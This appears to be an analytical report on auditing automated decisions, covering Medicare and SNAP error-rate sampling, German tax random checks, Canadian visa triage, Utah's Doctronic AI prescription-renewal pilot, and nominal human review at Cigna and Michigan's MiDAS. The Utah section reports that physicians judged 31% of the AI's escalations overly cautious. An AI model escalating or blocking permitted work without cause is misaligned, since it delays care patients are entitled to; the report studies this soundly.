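The Comprehensive Error Rate Testing programme (CERT) estimates how much of this money Medicare should not have paid. Its sample is stratified by type of service and month. It samples some groups more heavily, for instance where payments are large or where a provider's profile suggests improper billing. Reviewers then compare the provider's medical records with Medicare's payment rules.

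After weighting the claims to correct for the uneven sampling, CERT calculates an error rate for each contractor that pays claims:

(weighted improper dollars in the sample) / (weighted dollars paid in the sample).

Dividing by the sample's own payments reduces the effect of chance, because a sample with unusually expensive claims tends to raise both figures. The national rate weights each contractor's rate by the amount that contractor paid. If one contractor paid $30 billion with a 5% error rate and another paid $10 billion with a 9% rate, the combined rate is 6%.

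For fiscal year 2025, CERT reviewed 37,651 claims and estimated an improper payment rate of 6.55%, with a 95% interval from 5.9% to 7.2%. This amounts to $28.8 billion out of $439.9 billion, and all but about $1 billion of it was overpayment. Simply counting claims as right or wrong would give an equally wide interval with only about 5,600 claims. CERT needs more because claims vary enormously in dollar amount and the sample also has to support separate estimates for many services.

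Estimates for single states are much less precise. South Carolina's rate is based on 656 claims, and its interval runs from 0.7% to 26.7%. If every claim had been worth the same and either wholly right or wholly wrong, a sample of that size would have given a margin of error of under three percentage points. For an insurer whose payments vary this much, the simple formulas for audit samples will probably understate the margin of error for the money paid wrongly, even if they are correct for the number of wrong cases.

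The share of claims with errors can differ widely from the share of money paid improperly. In a sample of inpatient claims from skilled nursing facilities, 36% contained an error, but only 11.8% of the money paid to such facilities was improper. Many of the errors changed only part of the payment.

The evidence is also old by the time it appears. The 2025 rate covers claims from July 2023 to June 2024, and the government published it in January 2026, about two years after the average claim. Deng's smallest non-zero allowance for online payments, 0.01 percentage points a day, adds up to more than seven points over two years, which is larger than the rate itself. CERT is useful for judging whether Medicare's payment rules work, but it is far too slow for deciding when to suspend automatic payment.

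### Improper payments and missing documents

An improper payment is one that fails Medicare's payment requirements, which is not the same as fraud. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the term includes underpayments and payments where reviewers had too little information to judge. In the 2025 sample, insufficient documents accounted for 53% of improper payments and a complete lack of documents for another 12%. Medically unnecessary treatment made up 15%, wrong billing codes 11%, and other errors the rest.

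A payment classed as "medically unnecessary" may still be for a patient who needed the treatment. For example, reviewers found 119 claims for hip or knee replacements where the hospital should have billed the operation as outpatient surgery instead of admitting the patient.

The true share of money paid improperly could be anywhere from about 2.3%, if all the missing documents would have supported the payments, to 6.55%, if none would have. Federal rules have a category for this uncertainty, the "unknown payment", which the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) defines as one that could be proper or improper, but the agency cannot tell which because documents are lacking.

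Fraud can push the true rate above that range, because a supplier who invents a service can also invent the paperwork. CMS acknowledges that it may count some fraudulent payments as correct because its reviewers did not recognise the fraud. The rate also leaves out some suspected fraud. Many of the errors for urological supplies came from claims whose payment CMS had suspended under Operation Gold Rush, a federal fraud case, and these count as errors of zero dollars.

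An office that audits its own approvals will face the same choice about missing documents. It is better to report incomplete files separately from confirmed false approvals, because counting every incomplete file as a false approval overstates the harm and counting none hides it.

### Auditors with a stake in the result

SNAP helps low-income households buy food. States decide which households qualify and how much they receive. Each state's own quality-control staff re-examine a random sample of households that receive benefits. Federal staff then recheck part of the sample and adjust the state's error rate for the disagreements they find. A separate sample covers refusals and terminations.

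SNAP's national payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, according to the agriculture department, which oversees the programme (USDA, 2026). The year before, it was 10.93%. Like Medicare's, the rate includes underpayments, and USDA (2025) notes that it does not measure fraud.

A high error rate can now cost a state a great deal of money. Grocery Dive reports that from fiscal 2028, states with error rates above 6% must pay at least 5% of their residents' SNAP benefits. Only ten states were below 6% in 2025, including Nebraska at 5.9%, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*.

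A hypothetical state distributes $1 billion in benefits a year and audits 1,000 households. For simplicity, all households get the same amount and every error concerns the whole benefit. The state owes at least $50 million if the audit finds 61 errors, a rate of 6.1%, but nothing if it finds 59. Sampling error alone could produce that difference, since the 95% interval around a rate of 6% runs from about 4.6% to 7.7%. APHSA (2026), the association of state human-services agencies, calls the rates "complex, sensitive measures that can fluctuate significantly". It has an obvious interest in that view, but the arithmetic supports it.

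States may also choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates. In the invented state, picking the lower of two such measurements would reduce the expected rate by about 0.4 points, even if staff made the same number of mistakes in both years.

States have distorted these audits before, when the stakes were smaller. In 2015 the agriculture department's inspector general found that some states had used consultants and review committees to lower their reported error rates instead of making fewer errors. They gave extra scrutiny only to files with a suspected error, with the aim of clearing them. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle Justice Department allegations that they had biased their reviews in this way. The agriculture department published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. The rate was 3.66% just before the gap and 6.30% just after it. Some of that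 increase may be real, but much of it probably reflects more honest counting.

To expose this kind of bias, someone without a stake has to recheck the files that auditors called correct and the files they dropped from the sample, as well as the errors they reported. Even a well-run programme can drop many files. CERT excluded 11,410 of the 49,061 claims it sampled for the 2025 rate, for reasons such as the claim having been returned to the provider. Nearly all the excluded claims came from hospitals and other institutions. Excluding files is defensible if the rules are fixed beforehand, but an auditor who can exclude a file after reading it can produce almost any error rate.

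Paying auditors for each error they find creates the opposite bias. Medicare's recovery auditors earn a share of the overpayments they identify. GAO found that hospital inpatient claims made up 78% of their reviews in 2013 but only about 30% of improper payments. Inpatient claims are expensive, so each error brought a larger fee. The agency that runs Medicare had expected the auditors to cover all types of claim and has since taken steps to broaden their work. By 2014 the inpatient share had fallen to 47%.

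WISeR, a Medicare scheme that began in 2026, creates a similar incentive at an earlier stage. According to MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, companies in the scheme use AI and data analytics to test prior authorization (approval before treatment) for selected services. They earn rewards for reducing unnecessary spending. Unless someone independent checks the refusals, a company could gain from a false refusal as easily as from a correct one, and a random audit of approvals alone would not detect the false refusals.

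### German tax: random cases as a test of the filter

Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code requires officials to check some tax returns at random. As Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz paraphrases it, they must select enough random cases and may not check only the points that the filter has flagged.

That last condition matters because officials are ordinarily supposed to check only the flagged points. If the filter has no rule for some kind of false deduction, only a full check of a random return is likely to find it. The law requires a "sufficient" number, which lets the tax administration decide how many returns to select. The audit court found that officials had checked the random returns no more thoroughly than others, so a legal duty doesn't ensure a real check.

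Auditors have also found problems in how tax offices assign taxpayers to risk classes, which affect how closely officials look at a return. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) examined 594 taxpayers' files with 2,256 assessments. The court of audit found that offices lacked clear criteria for the classes and warned that this endangered equal treatment. Evidence about a taxpayer's trustworthiness can change the class, so two offices could treat the same person differently.

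Bavaria's audit court, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, wanted the state to reconsider the risk-class model altogether because of its serious defects. The court records that in May 2022 the state parliament asked the government to fix the risk-management system, review the model and push for higher priority for the IT projects meant to test the system. The finance ministry's reply that November discussed quality-assurance teams for the randomly selected cases.

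Section 88(5) also forbids publishing details of the filter if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation. But publishing an error rate from the random cases would reveal much less than publishing the filter's rules, and it would let outsiders judge whether the filter works.

### Canada: automated findings on eligibility

Canada's system began in 2018 as a pilot for online visa applications from China, according to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. In January 2022, the department extended it to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

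The system automatically approves eligibility for routine applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. IRCC leaves the rest of the decision to an officer, as it does with visitor records. Officers receive the remaining applications in groups sorted by complexity.

Earlier approvals are a sensible sign of low risk, since most travellers approved before have kept to the rules. But relying on them can also preserve a mistake. If an officer wrongly approved someone in 2020, that approval may help put them in the routine group until 2030, and each further approval would extend the period.

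The government rated the visa system at impact level 2 out of 4, according to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* comes with a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. That review is weak evidence about the current version because it dates from 2018, before the federal directive on automated decisions took effect and before the department extended the system beyond the pilot.

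IRCC (2023) gives more detail on safeguards for a separate triage tool, which uses only rules written by staff. Officers are trained not to let the sorting influence their decisions, and the manual describes the groups as administrative, with no bearing on a client's risk. These safeguards may have limited effect, because an officer who handles hundreds of files from one group will learn how often they turn out to be straightforward.

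The department also monitors whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decision as that tool. Suppose 97% of the applications that the tool approves deserve approval. An officer who approves them all without reading them will agree with the tool every time, while an officer who makes no mistakes will agree 97% of the time. A high agreement rate can therefore mean that the tool is accurate or that officers are not checking the files. Independent review would make the rate more informative, as would planting a few files that officers should refuse.

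### What random and targeted audits find

Targeted audits find more errors per file than random ones. GAO's *Improper Payments* reports that in fiscal 2007 Medicare's contractors reviewed 0.5% of 8.7 million home health claims before payment, mostly from agencies with unusual billing patterns. They denied more than 40% of the claims they reviewed, in whole or in part. In CERT's 2025 sample, 13.3% of home health claims contained an error. The years and review rules differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but applying the 40% to all home health claims would probably have greatly overestimated the error rate.

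Random audits can also show where to focus reviews. In the 2025 data, 17.8% of the money paid for hospital stays of one day or less was improper, compared with 1.3% for stays of more than five days. GAO could show that the recovery auditors were concentrating too heavily on inpatient claims only because random sampling gave it a reliable figure for those claims' share of improper payments.

Random audits are poor at detecting concentrated fraud. If a gang submits 10,000 false claims among a billion, a simple random sample of 37,651 will contain 0.4 of them on average. An analyst who notices that one supplier's catheter sales have multiplied will find the scheme much sooner. Medicare therefore has one set of contractors investigate suspicious claims, while CERT measures the overall rate of improper payments.

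### What these programmes cannot show about causes

In CERT's data on equipment and medical services, 30% of the lines that a person had reviewed contained an error, compared with 21% of those without review. This difference doesn't show that human review causes errors, because contractors tend to review claims that already look suspicious. Only 166 lines had any human review, and the percentages are unweighted.

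Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Medicare's improper payment rate rose from 3.6% in 2008 to 12.4% in 2009, almost entirely because reviewers recorded more cases of insufficient documentation and unnecessary treatment. Stricter reviewing is the more likely explanation, because hospitals and doctors are unlikely to have become three times as careless in a year.

The recent decline has a similar problem. According to CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data*, the rate fell from 7.66% in 2024 to 6.55% in 2025, more than chance would easily explain. Nearly all of that drop came from fewer cases of insufficient documentation. Doctors may have kept better records, or sent in more of the records they already had. The agency says its integrity work has helped to lower the rate in recent years, which may also be true.

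Comparisons between programmes don't settle the question either. HealthExec reports GAO's finding that in 2017 insufficient documentation affected 6.1% of Medicare payments but 1.3% of payments in Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. Medicare's higher rate could reflect worse record-keeping, stricter requirements or more demanding reviewers.

Some audits record where an error arose. In the latest estimate for insurance subsidies paid through the federal health exchange, manual errors caused 47% of improper payments. For instance, staff accepted documents whose names or birth dates did not match the application closely enough. The exchange therefore knows that these mistakes happened in human review, but not whether software, more time or better training would prevent them.

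To learn whether automatic approval itself adds errors, an agency would have to send a random share of low-risk cases to human review before the decision, then audit both groups in the same way. Suppose review in the running example would cut the error rate in the low-risk tier from 1% to 0.4%. Auditors who caught every error would need about 2,400 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. At 160 audits a month, auditing both groups would take two and a half years.

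## A case followed closely: prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an American health-technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Under the plan, physicians check every renewal in advance at first, and eventually check only a small sample afterwards. The state has published the agreement, some of the results and its correspondence with critics, so outsiders can follow the case unusually closely.

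The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division promised not to pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as the company keeps to the agreement, which lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Prescription renewals began in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). Nonalgorithmic described the service as still running in November 2026, so the state has presumably granted the extension.

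### What the software checks

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

Patients first prove their identity through an outside service and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The software confirms that the name matches, reads the drug and dose, and searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for anything more recent. It then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. Finally, it compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

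A case goes to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication. Cases also go to a physician if their complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement doesn't specify. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a physician.

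The drug list is a fixed rule, but the risk tier within it depends largely on what the patient tells the software. A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail without symptoms can't report the problem.

### From full review to sampling

The agreement sets out three phases. The last column of the table applies the formula from the section on audit samples and assumes that physicians notice every error.

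| Phase | Cases a physician reviews | Timing | 95% upper bound on the error rate if none has an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All renewals for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | 1.2% |
| 2 | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | 0.3% |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards | 5.8% to 3.0% for one month of 1,000 renewals |

If physicians catch only half the errors, the bounds for the first two phases double, from 1.2% to 2.4% and from 0.3% to 0.6%. The company's founders said the system could serve tens of thousands of patients in its first year, according to Fortune (2026). Even an error rate of 0.3% would mean 60 wrong renewals among 20,000.

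Phase two provides much better evidence than phase one but protects patients less, because they may already be taking the drug when a physician finds a mistake. The agreement sets no deadline for these later reviews. Since the shortest renewal lasts 30 days, a review within two days could still prevent most of the harm, while a review at the end of the month would mainly provide data on errors.

The evidence becomes thin in phase three. If 1% of a month's 1,000 renewals are wrong, a 5% audit has a 39% chance of including at least one of the ten errors, and a 10% audit has a 63% chance. A plan for moving from full review to sampling should therefore set a fixed number of audits rather than a percentage, at least until the volume is large.

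### 250 patients or 250 per class of drug

Press accounts of the phases differ from the signed agreement, which has 250 patients in total. Fortune reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and 10% of later ones. Nonalgorithmic also gives 250 per group, followed by 1,000 reviewed afterwards. The count per category could be a later change, since the office's director can amend the plan in writing, or the company may have described its own practice to reporters.

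The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so 250 per class would mean reviewing 2,250 renewals in advance rather than 250. Spreading 250 patients over 192 drugs gives little more than one patient per drug on average, and a clean result would mostly concern the popular drugs. Counting per class would give the five drugs that prevent blood clots, where a mistake can kill, their own bound of 1.2%.

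Phase one also counts patients rather than renewals. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many users return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Physicians may therefore review well over 250 renewals in this phase. But three renewals for one patient are weaker evidence than three for different patients, because a missing diagnosis could make all three of that patient's renewals wrong.

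### What the agreement figures count

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The table combines accounts from Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

| Figure | Share of which cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | All cases | The AI recommended renewal |
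| 28% | All cases | The AI escalated to a physician |
| 91% | Recommended renewals | The first physician agreed |
| 97% | Recommended renewals | The first or the second physician agreed |
| 69% | Escalated cases | The physician thought escalation was right |
| 31% | Escalated cases | The physician thought it overly cautious |

The first physician didn't agree with 9% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually found the renewal appropriate on the information the AI had gathered, which raised the share of renewals a physician agreed with from 91% to 97%.

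Only the disputed cases got a second reading, which could raise the figure but not lower it. Out of 1,000 recommended renewals, the first physician would approve 910 and query 90, and the second would clear 60 of those 90. If the two are equally strict, the second physician would also have queried about 60 of the 910 that nobody reread. Both physicians would then agree with the AI in only about 850 cases. The same physicians' judgments could therefore give a figure of 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on whether a renewal must be approved by either physician, the first one or both.

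On these assumptions, the two physicians would agree with each other 88% of the time, slightly less often than one of them agrees with the AI. This fits the State of Utah's statement, in slides for its medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. The result is respectable for the software but weaker evidence that the renewals were safe, because the software and both physicians may have lacked the same facts.

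The move from 91% to 97% makes this problem worse. A physician who asks for a blood test is saying the file doesn't contain enough information to decide. A second physician reviewing the same file can disagree that the test is needed, but can't find out what it would have shown.

The escalation figures are more reassuring. The AI sent more than a quarter of cases to a person, and physicians thought nearly a third of those escalations were unnecessary. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, it will need a new count, because the newly approved cases will be ones the old version would have sent to a person.

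### The figures from October

Later data were less favourable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state and published them with KUER, a public radio station, on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI.

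Fewer than 600 of the 2,317 people who asked, or at most 26%, got a renewal from the AI. That is far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal in the first five months. The two figures cover different periods, and the 72% probably leaves out requests that ended before the AI reached a recommendation, for instance because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up.

The 13 cases matter more for safety. If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, at least 2.2% were wrong in the view of both physicians. The company's 97% leaves an error rate of 3%. At that rate, 13 errors would correspond to about 430 reviewed renewals, so the two sets of figures may well describe much the same thing. An error rate of 2.2% would mean more than 400 errors among 20,000 renewals without prior review.

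Two physicians' objections don't prove that a patient would have come to harm. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recorded no serious safety incidents in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the AI's disagreements with physicians up to then as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". But that was the company's own rating, and physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so the absence of incidents shows little about what the AI would do alone.

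The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. Nonalgorithmic's November account describes the planned phases but not which one the pilot had reached. Phase one could have ended much sooner under the agreement's count of 250 patients. Its length suggests that the state is either counting patients separately for each class of drug or wanted more evidence before going on, and both would be good reasons for delay.

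### The board's objection and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension on 20 April. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because doses need adjusting, side effects appear and people can stay on outdated treatment for years. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that when patients return after six months, their history or situation has often changed. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also disputed that renewals are low-risk enough to automate.

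The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to look at the data with them.

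The state's defence is a better response to the demand for suspension than to the board's argument. The board objected to renewals without a physician's judgement, while the state defended the current phase, in which physicians still review every renewal. That review is little evidence about whether the AI should later decide alone. It also protects patients only as well as the reviewers catch errors, and nobody in Utah appears to have measured how well they do.

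### Data the system does not see

The most specific criticism is that public materials don't show that the system can access patients' laboratory results or physicians' notes. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues make this point in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026, writing that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," as quoted by Nonalgorithmic.

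The state had conceded much of this in May, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full health record may also show falling kidney function, low blood pressure, a new pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. Officials acknowledged that this additional information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service mainly treats.

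They countered that ordinary renewals often rely on little information too. Covering physicians work through queues of refill requests without looking closely at each patient. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never seen, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. People who can't get a renewal may also stop taking a drug they need.

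I think this comparison is fair for a single renewal but weaker for a patient who keeps renewing, since the last examination gets older each time. An emergency refill in Utah covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, while Doctronic can renew for up to 90 days and then renew again. The agreement limits how many renewals a patient can get without a visit, but doesn't give the number.

The office considered three policies:

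- Require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's health record, or the patient to accept a free telehealth appointment.
- Recommend one of these and record the reason if the patient declines.
- Leave the pilot unchanged.

The office chose the recommendation, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider and a strict requirement might shut them out. That figure overstates the problem, because those patients could have taken the free appointment instead. The office also argued that physicians were already reviewing every renewal, but that reason applies only during phase one.

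Its other main reason was that the drug list already excluded medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. Nonalgorithmic notes that both need blood tests for safe use. The same memo calls for laboratory results before certain blood thinners are released, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug.

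The rules for particular drugs are the best part of the memo. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the software would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting painkillers and planned operations, and would send the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any of these. The first fill would last 30 days. The patient would see a physician at about day 90, and a physician would review the case twice a year after that. Long-term users of prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit by day 60 and then every quarter. The office also wanted flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, removed from the list. The state's slides record the removal of one drug, presumably flecainide.

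Requiring a recent blood test on file avoids the objection by Jaiswal and colleagues, because the software can detect a missing result. But the proposal covers only a few drugs, and a similar requirement makes just as much sense for levothyroxine.

### Who audits, and what would move the pilot back

Doctronic's physicians do the reviews, and the company reports the results to the state each month. In March, Michelle Mello of Stanford noted that Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since started one. The evaluation relies on ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor, according to Nonalgorithmic. This is still an improvement on the company's own reviews, because Doctronic gains from a high agreement rate, much as some American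 states gained from a low error rate in their food-assistance audits. Utah's newer health pilots seem to have outside evaluators from the start (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

The volunteers will learn more if they work from the full record and give their own decision before they see the AI's. Under the agreement, physicians in phase one review the AI's "renewal decision", so they presumably start from its answer. Someone has to mix recommended renewals with escalated cases before the volunteers receive them, because separate queues would reveal the AI's decision. The volunteers should also receive some renewals that both company physicians approved.

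The agreement doesn't specify any finding that would return the pilot to an earlier phase. It names benchmarks, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of them. One benchmark is the share of requests that the AI approves, which could rise because the system had improved or because its screening had become less strict. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Officials told the board they could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, but without numbers, nobody can say in advance what would count as missing one.

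A workable rule needs two parts. One confirmed error that could have caused serious harm should immediately return that class of drug to review before a decision. For lesser errors, the state could set a threshold, such as returning all renewals to that review if 50 audits in a month found two or more errors. If auditors made no mistakes, the audits would reach this threshold in 9% of months at a true error rate of 1%, and in 72% of months at a rate of 5%.

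At its current size, however, the pilot couldn't supply 50 audits from a 5–10% sample. It completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, an average of at most 67 a month, so auditors in phase three would receive between three and seven files a month. If 2.2% of renewals were wrong, a month's audit would have between a 6% and a 14% chance of including one. If a year of audits found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would still be between 3.7% and 7.2%, no lower than the rate at which both physicians already object.

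Sampling would also save little work. If a review takes ten minutes, a physician can check all 67 renewals in advance in about 11 hours a month. Utah has little reason to leave phase one until demand grows substantially.

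## Investigations: human review in name only, and the legal tests for it

Doubts like those about Utah's reviewing physicians have led elsewhere to lawsuits and official complaints about systems in which a person formally made the decision but may have added nothing to it. Three well-documented examples involve an American health insurer, Michigan's unemployment agency and the UK's Home Office. In each, the software mainly followed fixed rules, and the disputes are about decisions that went against people.

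### Cigna: refusals signed in batches

Cigna's PxDx process (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the diagnosis on a medical bill is on a list of those for which the company considers the treatment necessary. If it is, the software pays the claim. If not, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for refusal. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company documents, that these doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

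At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' work for about 75 full-time doctors.

Saving doctors' time also made many of the refusals worthwhile. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a doctor had properly reviewed each one at a cost of $200, the change would have lost money. Cigna's process cut the review cost *c* in the theory section's cost rule almost to zero, but a review that cheap probably catches almost no mistakes.

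Cigna replied that the process automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles, and that its refusals are less than 1% of the company's total claims. The process covers about 50 cheap tests and procedures, and patients have already had the treatment when their claims are processed. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. The company also told reporters that a doctor reviews each unmatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. The limit of 50 fits the former doctor's account, and at the reported average speed, a batch of 50 takes one minute.

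The 94% is reassuring about how often patients get paid, but we can't tell from it whether the other 6% deserved refusal. We can't tell from appeals either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. ProPublica later reported that a US House committee had asked Cigna for documents and that several regulators were also making inquiries.

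Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors make the decisions because they operate the system. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), the judge held that Cigna could not read this promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also thought that a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

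This ruling is useful for its reasoning, but it does not establish what Cigna's doctors did, because at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) notes that the same order dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits, and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had never processed their bills. Patients may find it hard to tell which route their case took, and they can't challenge the route if they don't know which one it was.

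By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed to argue in writing from October 2026 to March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action, Snyder, is under way in Connecticut.

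### Michigan: people who had to follow the flow chart

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud among people who had claimed benefits. The software worked through logic trees, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. Failing to return a questionnaire, for example, led to a finding of fraud. The system then stopped the person's benefits and imposed a penalty. The agency also seized wages and tax refunds, and most people learned of the finding only after the time to appeal had run out, according to the same court's earlier ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019).

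The best error figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own final review of cases from October 2013 to August 2015, described in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covers 62,784 cases in which the agency imposed a fraud penalty and nobody appealed.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed later |
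|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports usually give an error rate of 93%, which comes from a first review of about 22,000 computer-only cases reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (December 2016). If those cases are part of the 40,195 and their results stood, about 75% of the rest were reversed, so the first batch was not typical. The summary of the 2019 ruling attributes the first review to the state's Auditor General, while other reports describe a review by the agency.

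In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The fraud findings were still wrong, and those findings triggered the penalty, which could reach 400% according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database.

The error rate was half as high in cases referred to investigators, but their work may not be the reason. The agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer, so the referred ones may simply have been stronger. The review also leaves out cases that investigators cleared, so we can't use it to calculate what share of errors they caught. It does show that about 9,900 false findings got past a process that involved people.

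One reason is that the staff had little freedom to disagree. In a case brought by several claimants, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the software may not have decided everything by itself, but that the agency's logic trees required a fraud finding when a questionnaire went unanswered. A conscientious employee following those trees would have reached the same result as the software.

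The agency's method of estimating wages had a similar effect. For example, someone might earn 1,000 a week for six weeks, then lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging the 6,000 over all thirteen weeks gives about 460 a week, which looks like hidden income while the person was unemployed. This averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in an interim count of cases with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The federal labour department later disallowed the practice. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of these reversals reflect missing evidence.

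The agency stopped computer-only fraud findings in August 2015, and in 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. It also settled a federal lawsuit by committing to the practices it had adopted since 2015 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). A new state law required human verification of fraud findings, but that would have done little for people whose cases an employee had already handled under the old logic trees.

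Other lawsuits took longer. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let claimants pursue the claim that officials had violated their right to a fair procedure. In 2023 a divided panel of the court sharply criticised the system but decided that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). A separate class action in the state courts, Bauserman, ended in a $20 million settlement. A judge gave it final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, 2024, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*).

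### The Home Office: rejecting takes more work than accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, quotes the department's description of IPIC as a set of business rules that recommend which action officials should consider next.

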